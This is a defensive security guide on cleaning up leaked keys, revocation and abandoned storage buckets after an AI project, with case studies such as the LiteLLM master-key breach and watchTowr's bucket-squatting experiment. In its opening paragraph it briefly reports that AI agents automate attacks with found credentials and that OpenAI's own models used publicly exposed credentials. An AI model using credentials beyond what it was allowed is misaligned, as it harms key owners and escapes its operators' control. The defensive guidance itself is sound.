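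An AI agent can now try a key elsewhere as soon as it finds one, which is the important change for someone cleaning up old keys. The FBI's notice of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the common signs of an attack by AI agents. Agents can also use credentials they find without a criminal operator. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its own models had used publicly exposed credentials.

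### How soon someone tries a planted key

Three experiments measured the delay with AWS keys. Cabra's company, Entro, posted keys on public sites around early 2025. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr planted keys in settings files on decoy web servers.

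| Experiment | Where the keys were | Number of keys | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Not given | 17 minutes after posting on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Codatus | GitHub repositories that became public | 75 | 6 minutes after exposure at the fastest |
| hrbrmstr | Settings files on decoy servers | 52 or 53 (the post gives both) | 10 seconds after the theft |

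The ten seconds can't be compared with the minutes above them. Cabra and Codatus measured from when the key became public, so their delays include the time it took somebody to find it, while hrbrmstr measured from when a thief took the key.

Codatus counted 139 uses of the keys by outsiders. Of these, 126 came from one operation that repeatedly checked whether the keys it had found still worked, and eight came from a scanner running TruffleHog. The other five came from a single machine that began to list the account's servers and databases. The three parties used keys from 32, 8 and 2 repositories respectively, so outsiders tried at most 42 of the 75 keys. No outsider used a key from the 15 repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

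Making a repository private again didn't stop people who already had the key from using it. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository was private. The automatic defence was also slow. GitHub reported the keys to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. SC Media reports that in Permiso's earlier decoy test, AWS sent a warning on the day the key appeared on GitHub, 25 June 2024, but didn't restrict the key until 1 August.

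Cabra's visitors looked into what the account offered before trying to use it. One checked how much the account was spending, and another asked nine times which AI models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, all of which failed because Entro had withheld that permission. Some requests came from a web browser, which suggests that people had taken over from the scripts.

The thieves in hrbrmstr's test disguised their requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers and looked for the settings files of several AI coding tools. They then tried the keys on Amazon's cheapest language model. hrbrmstr thinks they may have been checking keys for resale, looking for free use, or finding out what else the keys gave access to. A separate group took keys from the same decoys and checked how many emails and text messages the accounts could send.

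By the time a team discovers a key in public code, someone else has therefore almost certainly tested it. The team can still limit how long a thief can use it. The delay before the first test is probably longer for keys in a container image or a large dataset, because a collector has to download and unpack far more data, but none of the three experiments put keys in either. The SANS writer's keys outside GitHub also went untested for days.

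The same speed makes a decoy key a good alarm. The team can leave a key with no permissions in a retired bucket and get a warning when somebody tries it. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes a controlled test in which the company ran ARTEX 59 times in an AWS environment containing decoys. Every run touched at least one decoy, and most did so within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, and an attacker who expects them might take more care, but a decoy key costs so little that it is still worth having.

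### A rule for the order of work

The team needs a rule that it can apply to a list in an hour. A workable one multiplies three numbers and divides by a fourth:

priority = live × reach × power ÷ hours

*Live* is 0 if the issuer has rejected the key or the file is gone, and 1 otherwise. A key the team can't test counts as live.

*Reach* is 10 if outsiders can access the item now, 3 if all staff and contractors can, and 1 if only a few named people can. The team scores a key by the widest reach it has ever had, because someone may have kept a copy.

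*Power* is 10 if the item exposes customers' data, controls an account or can change something that other people run. It is 3 if the item can spend money or reveal internal documents, and 1 if it can do little. The scores are widely spaced because a scale of one to three would greatly understate how much the harms differ.

*Hours* is the working time needed to make the item safe without breaking something the company needs. It depends partly on how easy the item is to replace.

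Here is the rule applied to five invented leftovers from Returns-1:

| Item | Live | Reach | Power | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key for a paid AI service, in the readable log of a demo app | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Old vector database of customers' letters, open without a login | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| Token that can replace the public model's files, in a repository open to all staff | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
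| Storage key for the twenty checkpoints, in the lead engineer's password manager | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| GitHub token in a public fork, already revoked | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The key for the AI service comes before the database of customers' letters because it is quicker to fix. Suppose the product of the first three numbers measures the harm per hour of delay, and one person does all the work. If they start with the key, it stays open for half an hour and the database for two and a half, so the total harm is 30 × 0.5 + 100 × 2.5 = 265. If they start with the database, the total is slightly worse, at 100 × 2 + 30 × 2.5 = 275. If two people are available, they should do both jobs at once.

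The database takes two hours because the team first wants to find the owner of the script that still queries it. The storage key takes a day because the team has to find out what else uses it.

### What the stolen AI key could cost

For a key that spends money, the team can replace the rough score with an estimate:

cost = price per call × calls per hour × hours until somebody stops it

Suppose each call costs one cent and a reseller's customers make 20 calls a second, or 72,000 an hour. That comes to $720 an hour. If the abuse starts at six on Friday evening and someone notices at nine on Monday morning, it lasts 63 hours and costs $45,360.

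Some published figures are higher. Cabra cites an estimate of more than $46,000 for a single day. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 83 times the rate assumed here. At one cent each, those requests would cost about $2,000. Few ordinary accounts could keep up that rate for a weekend, because AI companies usually limit how fast a customer can send requests.

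The number of hours is the easiest of the three to change. A strict spending limit of $500 would stop the abuse after about 42 minutes. It would also stop every other program on the same account, so the company would avoid a large bill but have an outage. If the demo app has its own key and limit, reaching the limit stops only the demo, which nobody needs any more.

### Where the rule fails

The score for power is a guess, and a limited key can give access to much more than its permissions suggest. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an attack that Sysdig investigated. An intruder with exposed AWS keys became an administrator in under ten minutes, then used the victim's AI models and graphics processors. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, the stolen key belonged to a user with limited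 permissions, but that user could change a small program that had wider ones.

The team would probably have given this key a 3. The team should score keys by what they can change as well as what they can open, and give a 10 to any key that can edit a program that runs with administrator rights. A 10 is also the safer guess when nobody knows whether a key can do this.

The arithmetic above assumes a fixed list that the team will finish. If the list keeps growing, dividing by hours can leave serious problems waiting. A publicly exposed key with full control of an account would score 100 before the division, but if it took 40 hours to replace, its priority would be only 2.5, and new quick jobs could push it back week after week. So anything that scores 100 before the division needs someone working on it the same day, even if they can only reduce the key's access at first. Slow, low-scoring items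 like the storage key need a set date.

If there is evidence that a stranger has already used a key, the team should treat this as a break-in, whatever the key's score. The team needs to revoke the key and keep the logs so it can find out what the stranger did.

The rule also scores each item separately, but an attacker can combine them. A configuration file that names a bucket scores 1 for power, and a storage key without a bucket name may look useless to someone who finds it. If both are in the same public fork, the team should score them as one item, using the power score for access to the bucket.

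## Revoking credentials and checking that they no longer work

Several keys are near the top of the furniture company's priority list. Deleting the files that contain them, which may be the team's first instinct, removes one copy of each key but doesn't revoke it. The service that issued the key checks it against its own record. Deleting a notebook doesn't change that record, so a copy of the key in somebody's downloads folder still opens the same database.

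Closing the place where a key was exposed doesn't disable the key either. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a scan of self-hosted code servers and container registries that companies had left open by mistake. The scan found 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked. About 18% of the container registries became unreachable within weeks, but in several cases the exposed keys still worked afterwards.

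### How many leaked keys work years later

GitGuardian also retests secrets it found in earlier years. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Its newest figures for later years are higher, at 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

Owners who revoke a key seem to do it early. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 keys stopped working within about a year, but the share of 2022 keys that still worked fell by only around six percentage points in all of 2025. At that pace, it would take about three more years to fall below half. GitGuardian labels the keys that stopped working "rotated", but a key can also stop working because it expired or somebody closed the account, so the figures probably overstate how many keys owners replaced.

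GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a container image, and nobody knows what will stop working if it is revoked. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages don't test it, because they would be the same if the owners had never learned of the leak.

### The order of work

If there is no sign that a stranger has used a key, the team can replace it before revoking it:

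1. *Find what depends on the key.* McDaniel (2026), in *Credential Rotation Blast Radius*, lists eight things to establish: whether the key works, where it has leaked, what it permits, which programs use it, which vaults hold it, where other copies are, who owns it, and how to go back if the replacement fails.
2. *Issue a replacement.* Each program should get its own key, with only the permissions it needs.
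3. *Switch over.* Many programs read a key only when they start, so they need a restart. A container image with the key inside needs rebuilding.
4. *Revoke the old key at its issuer.*
5. *Test that it fails.*
6. *Read the logs for the exposed period*, which runs from the day outsiders could first reach the key to the moment it stopped working.
7. *Look for further keys* that somebody could have created or found with the first one.

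If a stranger has used the key, the team should revoke it first and accept the outage.

The old storage key in the lead engineer's password manager opens the bucket with the twenty checkpoints. Suppose it also opens the bucket that the finance department's yearly job uses. Amazon's keys have two parts, a secret and an identifier that can safely appear in logs, so the team can search its settings for the identifier without spreading the secret. The search finds the finance job. The checkpoints don't need a new key, but the job does, so the team gives it one that can only read the finance bucket. The team then runs the job by hand instead of waiting for its scheduled run in January.

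Amazon also lets an administrator deactivate a key before deleting it. This is a sensible first step for a key that no outsider has seen, because the team can reactivate it in a minute if something breaks.

### When an error message proves nothing

A refused request is weak evidence that a key no longer works. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their company's vault, which stores keys and adds them to an AI agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. One request to an economic-data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. That request would have failed whether or not the key still worked, so it could not have confirmed a revocation.

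The study paired tests that should fail with a test that should succeed, because a machine with no network connection would otherwise have passed. Similarly, the team sends a harmless request with the old key before revoking it, then repeats the request with both the old and new keys afterwards. The old key should be accepted the first time and refused the second, and the new key should be accepted. For internal databases, the test has to run inside the company's network.

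Access can also continue after a credential is revoked. Changing a database password doesn't usually close connections that are already open. On Amazon's cloud, anyone who has a user's key can exchange it for temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours, and deleting the key doesn't cancel them. The administrator also has to remove the user's permissions.

### Five kinds of credential

How to revoke a credential depends on how the service checks it. A *static API key* is a fixed string that the issuer looks up in its records. A *cloud service-account key* belongs to an account made for a program instead of a person. A *signed storage link* is a web address with a signature that lets anyone who has the link open certain files.

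When somebody lets an app act on their account, the app often receives a short-lived access token and a *refresh token*, which it trades for new access tokens. A *self-contained token* carries its own permissions and expiry date, with a signature. The service can check the signature and date quickly because it doesn't have to look anything up, but this also means there is no record for an administrator to delete.

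| Credential | Usual lifetime | Scope | How to revoke it | What can outlast revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone revokes it | Often a whole account | Delete it at the issuer | Other keys made with it |
| Cloud service-account key | Often has no expiry date | Everything the program's account may do | Delete it at the cloud provider | Temporary tokens obtained with it |
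| Signed storage link | Until the date its maker chose | Anything from one file to a whole storage account | Delete the stored policy it depends on, or replace the key that signed it | Nothing, but replacing the key also breaks other links |
| Refresh token | Weeks to years | What the user approved | Withdraw the app's access at the issuer | The latest access token, until it expires |
| Self-contained token | Minutes to a day | Whatever the issuer wrote into it | Wait for it to expire, unless the service keeps a list of cancelled tokens | The token itself, if there is no such list |

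### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

From 2020 to 2023, a signed storage link exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data. Researchers had published image-recognition models on GitHub and told readers to use the link to download them from Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account. Besides the models, the account held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees.

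The link also gave full control, so anyone who had it could change or delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and run code on the computers of people who followed the download instructions. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports that anyone did this.

The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. The expiry date worked as intended, since it stopped an old link and brought it to somebody's attention, but on 6 October that person extended it to 2051. As a result, the exposure lasted about 1,069 days instead of 442.

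Microsoft (2023) says that its own scanner had already found the link, but that the company wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the link on 24 June. A new link was added to the repository on 7 July, so the published download presumably didn't work for 13 days, which was reasonable given the need to cut off access to the account quickly.

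Revoking a link of this type is awkward. The user's browser creates the signature, so Azure has no list of the links, and an administrator can cancel one only by replacing the account key that signed it. This cancels every other link signed with that key. Someone who steals an account key can also make links that nobody knows about, so the team has to replace a leaked key even if all the links it knows of are harmless.

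Microsoft recommends tying each link to a stored access policy, a rule kept on the server that an administrator can delete, and limiting the link's lifetime to an hour or less. That limit works for a program that can request a new link, but not for a public download page. For sharing with outsiders, Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account is more practical, because a link that is too broad then exposes only files meant to be shared.

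Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, while Microsoft says the leak put no other internal services at risk. Both could be true if the passwords had stopped working, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it reached its conclusion.

### LiteLLM's unrevoked master key

LiteLLM, which makes the gateway program of the same name, describes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) how it left a leaked key working. On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing a master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents went into a public repository. The company soon noticed, overwrote the upload and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

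The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token came from the account that owned LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights, although a token limited to proposing changes would have been enough. Because GitHub had issued it after a two-factor login, sensitive changes didn't require the second factor again.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives times for most of what followed.

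| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | The attacker uses the master key to take the owner's token, then uses that to steal two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the release system's protections and points it at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The malicious version appears on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
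| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The last malicious container images are gone |

The attacker first sought normal approval for the change to the release system but failed, because few people could approve it. They then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction. Publishing a release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang concedes that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

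The malicious version of LiteLLM stole credentials from the machines that installed it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. That figure overstates the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times. About four and a half hours after the upload, well after PyPI had quarantined the package, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach when Martin wrote.

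LiteLLM's first theory of the attack was incomplete. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary from early on 23 October, the company thought the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an exposed internal server, but the company did not yet know how the break-in began. If it had revoked only the tokens this theory implicated, the master key could have survived a second time. Instead, it decided to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier, and temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation.

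### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window tells the team which logs to read:

exposure window = time of revocation − time of first exposure

LiteLLM's master key became public on 27 May. The first known use came 136 days later, on 10 October, and the malicious release came 147 days after the leak. If the company had revoked the key within an hour of the upload, outsiders could have used it for at most an hour.

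Suppose the platform kept its logs for 90 days. On 21 October they would go back only to 23 July, leaving 147 − 90 = 57 days with no record. If the logs showed no use of the key, the team would know only that nobody had used it since 23 July. For the missing 57 days, the team would have to check what the key could change, such as accounts, permissions and code, for changes that nobody on the team remembers making.

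Each stolen key also has its own period of exposure. The attacker had the owner's GitHub token for 11 days before the release, so the GitHub logs also need to be reviewed, starting from 10 October. The attacker deleted some of these logs, which is a good reason to keep copies of important logs in a separate account.

A gap of 136 days is surprising, given that strangers tried the decoy AWS keys within minutes. The master key to one company's own server may have had no standard format for a collector to recognise, or somebody may have used it earlier without leaving a trace.

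### Ghost Token: a token that outlived its app

Deleting an app doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that grant access to it. Gu and colleagues found an example on Hugging Face and named it Ghost Token. When a user opens a private demo app, Hugging Face issues a self-contained token that is valid for 24 hours and identifies the app by its account name and app name. Hugging Face also lets new users take the names of deleted accounts.

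An attacker who guesses which name a company will choose can register it first, create a private app, obtain a token and delete everything. If the company then registers the same name and creates an app with the expected title within 24 hours, the attacker's old token opens it, even if the new app is private. The token is accepted because its signature is genuine, its date is valid and the name matches, and the check does not detect that the name has a new owner.

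The attacker has to guess both the account name and the app name, and repeat the process to keep a fresh token. Gu and colleagues found that 51% of 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub. Of those organisations' apps, 4.9% had exactly the same name as one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. So the account name is often easy to guess, but the app name usually isn't. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts and don't report any real attack that used it.

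The study doesn't list the flaws that Hugging Face has fixed, so it is unclear whether Ghost Token is among them. It was probably still open when the researchers wrote to app owners, because the study counts it among the platform's authorization flaws and says that such flaws were still open then.

The researchers recommend that platforms make such tokens revocable and restrict the reuse of important names. Identifying each app by a permanent number that is never reused would also work, because the new app would have a different number. A company opening an account can protect itself by waiting a day before creating a private app. Once the company holds the account name, the attacker can't create another app under it, and any token the attacker already has will expire during the wait.

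Twenty-four hours is also long for a token that is sent in a web address and can end up in a log. Gu and colleagues found 15 public apps whose readable logs contained tokens that a stranger could use to open the developer's editing panel and change the app's code.

### When the issuer revokes a key

Issuers sometimes revoke keys without waiting for the owner. In May 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its platform for hosting demo apps, and suspected that an intruder had read some of the keys developers had stored there. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) says the company revoked some of its own tokens found among those keys and emailed their owners. It could only advise users to replace keys issued by other companies. SC Media reports that Hugging Face also removed tokens shared by whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had used a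 token, and added a key management service for stored keys.

Automatic revocation seems to help a lot, since almost none of the npm tokens in Truffle Security's GitHub scan still worked, while most of the database logins did.

The harm from revoking leaked keys is harder to measure because there are few counts of the outages it causes. A company whose payment system uses a leaked key may learn of the leak when the key is revoked and customers can't pay. Anyone with a copy of a key could cause an outage on purpose by publishing it so that it gets revoked, though they could usually do more harm by using it.

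AWS removes only a leaked key's most dangerous permissions, as it did in the Codatus experiment. This lets harmless programs keep running, but the removal can come hours too late and can break any program that needs those permissions.

If a key can be used to delete data or spend a lot of money, revoking it immediately usually does less harm than waiting for the owner to read an email, even if it causes an outage of a few hours. The case for revoking immediately is even stronger for a retired project, because very little should still depend on its keys. The furniture company can decide in advance which keys its staff may revoke without waiting for the owner. These could include all the keys from Returns-1 once the finance job has its own.

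### Short-lived identity tokens

A program that can prove its identity doesn't need to store a key. For example, when a job on a build system needs to publish a package, the build system signs a statement that names the job and its repository. The package store checks the signature and compares the names with a rule that the package's owner set up earlier. If they match, the store issues a token that expires within minutes. PyPI's version, Trusted Publishing, issues tokens that last 15 minutes. The large cloud providers offer similar arrangements.

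Revoking a project's credentials removes the kind of leftover that causes most of the problems. If someone finds a revoked token in the logs nine months after the project ends, it won't work. Long-lived secrets made up 60% of the policy breaches that GitGuardian counted in its 2026 report.

But the store checks the requester's identity, and an attacker who controls the build system can make requests under that system's identity. After an earlier attack in March 2026, LiteLLM announced a separate release repository and Trusted Publishing, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. In October, the attacker didn't need to steal a PyPI password because they changed what the official release system built, and the system published it.

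Short-lived tokens can also depend on a long-lived key. A GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity on GitHub, uses a private key to request tokens that last an hour. The key does not expire, so anyone who has it can keep requesting new tokens. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys of this type that still worked, some with administrator access.

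Giving a token a short lifetime or keeping a key in a vault doesn't limit what the credential can do. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats before and after adding their vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for replaying a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements of their company's product, but the small drop makes sense, because a token with permission to delete a database can do so in its first minute.

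When the furniture company retires a project, it has to delete both the keys and the rules that link jobs to their permissions. Otherwise, a forgotten build job could keep getting new tokens for years.

Some older systems accept only passwords. Seven of the 19 working keys on the furniture company's list are passwords for internal databases, and the team may have to replace those by hand. If no program still uses a password, the team can delete the database user instead.

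## Deleting storage: surviving copies and bucket names that come free

Once its old keys no longer work, the furniture company can delete the files that nobody needs, starting with the twenty checkpoints of Returns-1. Deleting a file often leaves copies of it elsewhere. If the company also deletes the bucket, a stranger may be able to take its name and receive the data and requests that other programs still send to it.

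### What a delete command removes

Many buckets keep old versions of files so that people can undo mistakes. In such a bucket, an ordinary delete command only adds a *delete marker*, according to AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket*. The marker hides the file from normal lists, but the old version stays in storage and the owner keeps paying for it. The team could delete all twenty checkpoints, see an empty folder, and still be billed for 1.4 terabytes.

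Interrupted uploads can also leave pieces of files that don't appear in the bucket's file list. The cloud company CoreWeave lets a customer delete a bucket only when it contains no current files, old versions, delete markers or unfinished uploads. Those four items are a good checklist for any provider.

*Soft deletion* keeps a deleted file for a set period. Google Cloud does this by default for seven days, and the owner can extend the period to as many as 90. Nobody can read the file during that time unless someone with the right permission restores it. After deleting a file, the owner can't shorten the wait, even by turning soft deletion off. This protects against an intruder who tries to delete everything, but it delays legitimate clean-up. If the bucket also keeps old versions, the first deletion only turns the file into an old version, and the soft-deletion period starts when somebody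 deletes that version.

The provider also keeps its own copies. Google Cloud (2018) says deleted data generally takes about two months to disappear from its active systems and up to 180 days from its backups. Google Cloud (2024) has since updated this account, so a company that has promised customers a deletion date should check the current terms.

Deleting an image's tag from a container registry may remove only the name, and any layers the image shares with other images have to stay. A file deleted from a model repository, like a deleted key, stays in the Git history until the team rewrites the history or deletes the repository.

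### Which copies the owner can reach

| Copy | Can the owner remove it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Old version in the same bucket | Yes | Delete each version separately |
| Soft-deleted file | Not directly | Wait for the period to end |
| Replica in another of the company's buckets | Yes | Turn off replication, then delete the replica too |
| The company's own backup | Yes | Delete it or let it expire |
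| The provider's internal backup | Not directly | Wait, or destroy the encryption key |
| Cached copy on a colleague's computer | Usually | Ask the colleague, or clear it remotely |
| Layer in the company's container registry | Yes | Delete every image that uses it, then run the registry's clean-up |
| Public fork | No | Ask the fork's owner or the hosting site |
| A stranger's download | No | Nothing works reliably |

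Replicas are easy to miss because replication usually doesn't copy every deletion. If it did, one mistaken deletion would destroy the data in both buckets. Caches are also easy to miss, because tools that download models commonly save a copy on each machine to avoid downloading it again. Seven engineers who tried Returns-1 may have seven copies.

### Destroying the encryption key

*Cryptographic erasure* makes many copies of a file unreadable at once by destroying their encryption key. If the storage service has encrypted a file, every copy in that form needs the same key, including copies in backups that the customer can't reach. Google uses this method in its storage service, and according to its 2018 paper, it works even before the backups expire. Destroying one key, commonly 32 bytes long, can make all 1.4 terabytes of checkpoints unreadable.

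This works only under certain conditions:

- *The key must cover every copy.* Choosing a new key for a bucket normally affects only files that people upload afterwards. A replica may also use a different key from the original.
- *No copy of the key can survive.* If the company supplied the key itself, it has to find its own backups of the key as well.
- *Nothing else can depend on the key.* If one key protects both the checkpoints and the finance department's bucket, destroying it would also destroy the model behind the January estimate.
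- *Nobody can have a decrypted copy.* A storage service decrypts a file before sending it to anyone with permission to read it, so cryptographic erasure has no effect on ordinary downloads.

It's safer to disable the key for a while before destroying it, because any program that still needs the files will fail while the team can still turn the key back on. A separate key for each project makes this much easier, but the company has to set that up before the project stores its first file.

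### The order of work

AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* gives an order for retiring a bucket whose contents have moved elsewhere. The owner updates everything that refers to the bucket, watches the number of requests until it reaches zero, and then waits for a further period, for which AWS suggests 14 days. A team with an orphaned bucket usually can't start that way because it doesn't know what refers to the bucket. It can block access first and use the failures to find out:

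1. *Block access.* The team first blocks the public, then denies access to everyone in the company except the people doing the clean-up.
2. *Watch for failed requests.* The access log should show which account or address made each request and which file it wanted. A bare count of requests is less useful, because it may include the company's own scanners.
3. *Repair or remove the references.* These may be in scripts, documentation, other people's code and services that write to the bucket.
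4. *Empty the bucket*, including old versions and unfinished uploads, unless the company has a duty to keep the records.
5. *Decide whether to delete the bucket or keep its name.*

Fourteen days is long enough to catch a nightly or weekly job, but it would miss a monthly report and almost certainly finance's yearly job. Waiting longer costs about $30 a month for the checkpoints. For a bucket of customers' letters, each extra month also gives somebody more time to steal them, so the team should wait less and ask more people.

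### What watchTowr received at 150 abandoned buckets

The last step matters because bucket names at the large cloud providers have traditionally been unique across all of a provider's customers, and after one customer deletes a bucket, another can use its name. Programs usually find a bucket by name and don't check who owns it. AWS warns that the new owner may receive requests intended for the old bucket.

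In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began an experiment to test how often this happens. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look* describes how researchers searched for references to deleted buckets on S3, Amazon's storage service, concentrating on names that governments, large companies, technology companies and major open-source projects seemed to have used. The researchers registered about 150 of these names as they found them, using the ordinary form for creating a bucket.

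In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests. That averages more than 50,000 per bucket, though a few buckets received a large share. The bill, including request logging, was a little over $400, or just under $3 per bucket.

The requests came from government networks in several countries, including NASA's, and from military networks, banks, universities, Fortune 500 companies and security companies. The harm an attacker could have done depended on whether the requesting program checked what it received.

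| What programs or people requested | Where the requests came from | What an attacker could probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Files that list the parts needed to build a program | Hundreds of build servers, with over a million requests | Put malicious code into the finished programs |
| Settings for VPN appliances, which let staff into a company's network from outside | Apparently newly started appliances | Take control of the appliance |
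| A tool for managing virtual machines | Several sensitive organisations, apparently including a payment company's card-processing servers | Run code on the machines |
| Update notices for GitUp, a Mac program | Tens of thousands of internet addresses | Show a false notice, but not install an update silently |
| Updates for a Linux antivirus program | Some very sensitive organisations | Very little, because the update tools check signatures |

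Old references can last for years. The Emscripten project, which makes a tool for running programs in web browsers, removed one of the buckets from its documentation in March 2015, but the bucket was still receiving requests for an installer more than nine years later. Almost 3,000 addresses requested files for Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021.

watchTowr recorded the requests but didn't send back anything harmful, so the experiment measured opportunity, not successful attacks. Some requests may have come from web crawlers that would never have run the files. The researchers also chose names that looked important, so most abandoned buckets surely get far less traffic than these. Even so, the card-processing servers and build servers are enough to show that a released name can be dangerous.

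AWS took over nearly all the buckets and blocked anyone from recreating them, while a VPN supplier took back its own. AWS told SecurityWeek (*Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*) that its services were working as expected and that the problem arose when customers deleted buckets that other applications still referred to. It also complained that watchTowr had not notified it before the research.

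Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, wanted AWS to stop anyone from registering a bucket name that a customer had used before, which he said would "entirely kill this vulnerability class" on S3 (The Record, *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*). It probably would, but it would also stop owners from reusing their own names or moving a bucket to another of their accounts. Reserving each name for its last owner would avoid most of this inconvenience.

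### What this means for AI models

The only AI-related request that watchTowr describes was for an installer connected with Anaconda, whose software many people use for data science and machine learning. Documentation for a related add-on pointed to the bucket, but watchTowr couldn't tell whether Anaconda had ever owned the bucket or whether somebody had mistyped the address. watchTowr doesn't mention any requests for model weights. There may have been some, because it leaves out much of what its researchers saw, but the experiment isn't evidence that people fetch models from abandoned buckets.

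A later demonstration, in *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), did involve models. The paper examined the software developers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. If a developer didn't choose a bucket, the software generated a name from the project's identifier and the region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

An attacker could therefore create the bucket first, receive the developer's model, and replace it with one that runs malicious code when loaded. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap before Google's service read the file, and an automatic function did it in about 0.8 seconds. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0 of the software, released on 15 April 2026.

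The test used a predictable bucket name, and the attack worked only if no bucket with that name existed yet. But a company that deleted its default bucket during a clean-up and kept using the faulty software would have made the attack possible again.

### Programs that keep sending data

A stranger who creates a bucket under a deleted bucket's name may also receive new data. Companies often set up services that copy logs or files into a bucket automatically, then forget about them. In June 2026, Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* reported tests in which researchers deleted such a bucket and re-created it under the same name in another customer's account. On Google Cloud and AWS, the services kept sending data to the new bucket. In Google's logging service, the settings still looked correct because they listed only the bucket's name.

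The main attack requires an intruder who already has permission to delete the bucket. Unit 42 notes that the same attack could work if the owner deletes the bucket but forgets about the service that writes to it, though the researchers did not demonstrate this. They had not seen a real attacker use the technique, but they expected such an attack to be hard to detect.

If the training jobs for Returns-1 copied their logs to a bucket every night, the team should turn off the copying before deleting the bucket. Otherwise, an attacker who registered the bucket's name might receive new customer data from a project the team thought had ended.

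### What the providers have changed

In March 2026 AWS introduced bucket names that belong to one customer. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that each name ends with the account number, the region and the letters "an". AWS rejects attempts by other accounts to use that ending, and the name stays reserved after the owner deletes the bucket. The feature costs nothing extra, but customers have to choose it. An administrator can require it for every new bucket in the company.

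The change does not protect older names. AWS can't rename a bucket, so the owner has to create a new one and copy the files to it. The old name stays on the shared list and becomes available if the owner deletes the old bucket. One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026), by a researcher who had raised the problem with AWS for years, acknowledges that its title is premature for this reason. Published set-up files that create buckets with predictable old-style names also remain at risk.

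On Google Cloud, someone else can usually take a deleted bucket's name within seconds, but if the owner deletes the whole project, the name may stay unavailable for weeks or longer. Soft deletion doesn't reserve a bucket's name. Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* says that if someone else takes the name, the owner can't restore the old bucket until the new one is deleted.

Google offers bucket names based on an internet domain, which only someone who has proved control of the domain can use. This presumably protects a company only while it keeps the domain. Since Unit 42's tests, Google has also changed how its data-copying services interact with buckets, but Unit 42 doesn't explain the change in detail.

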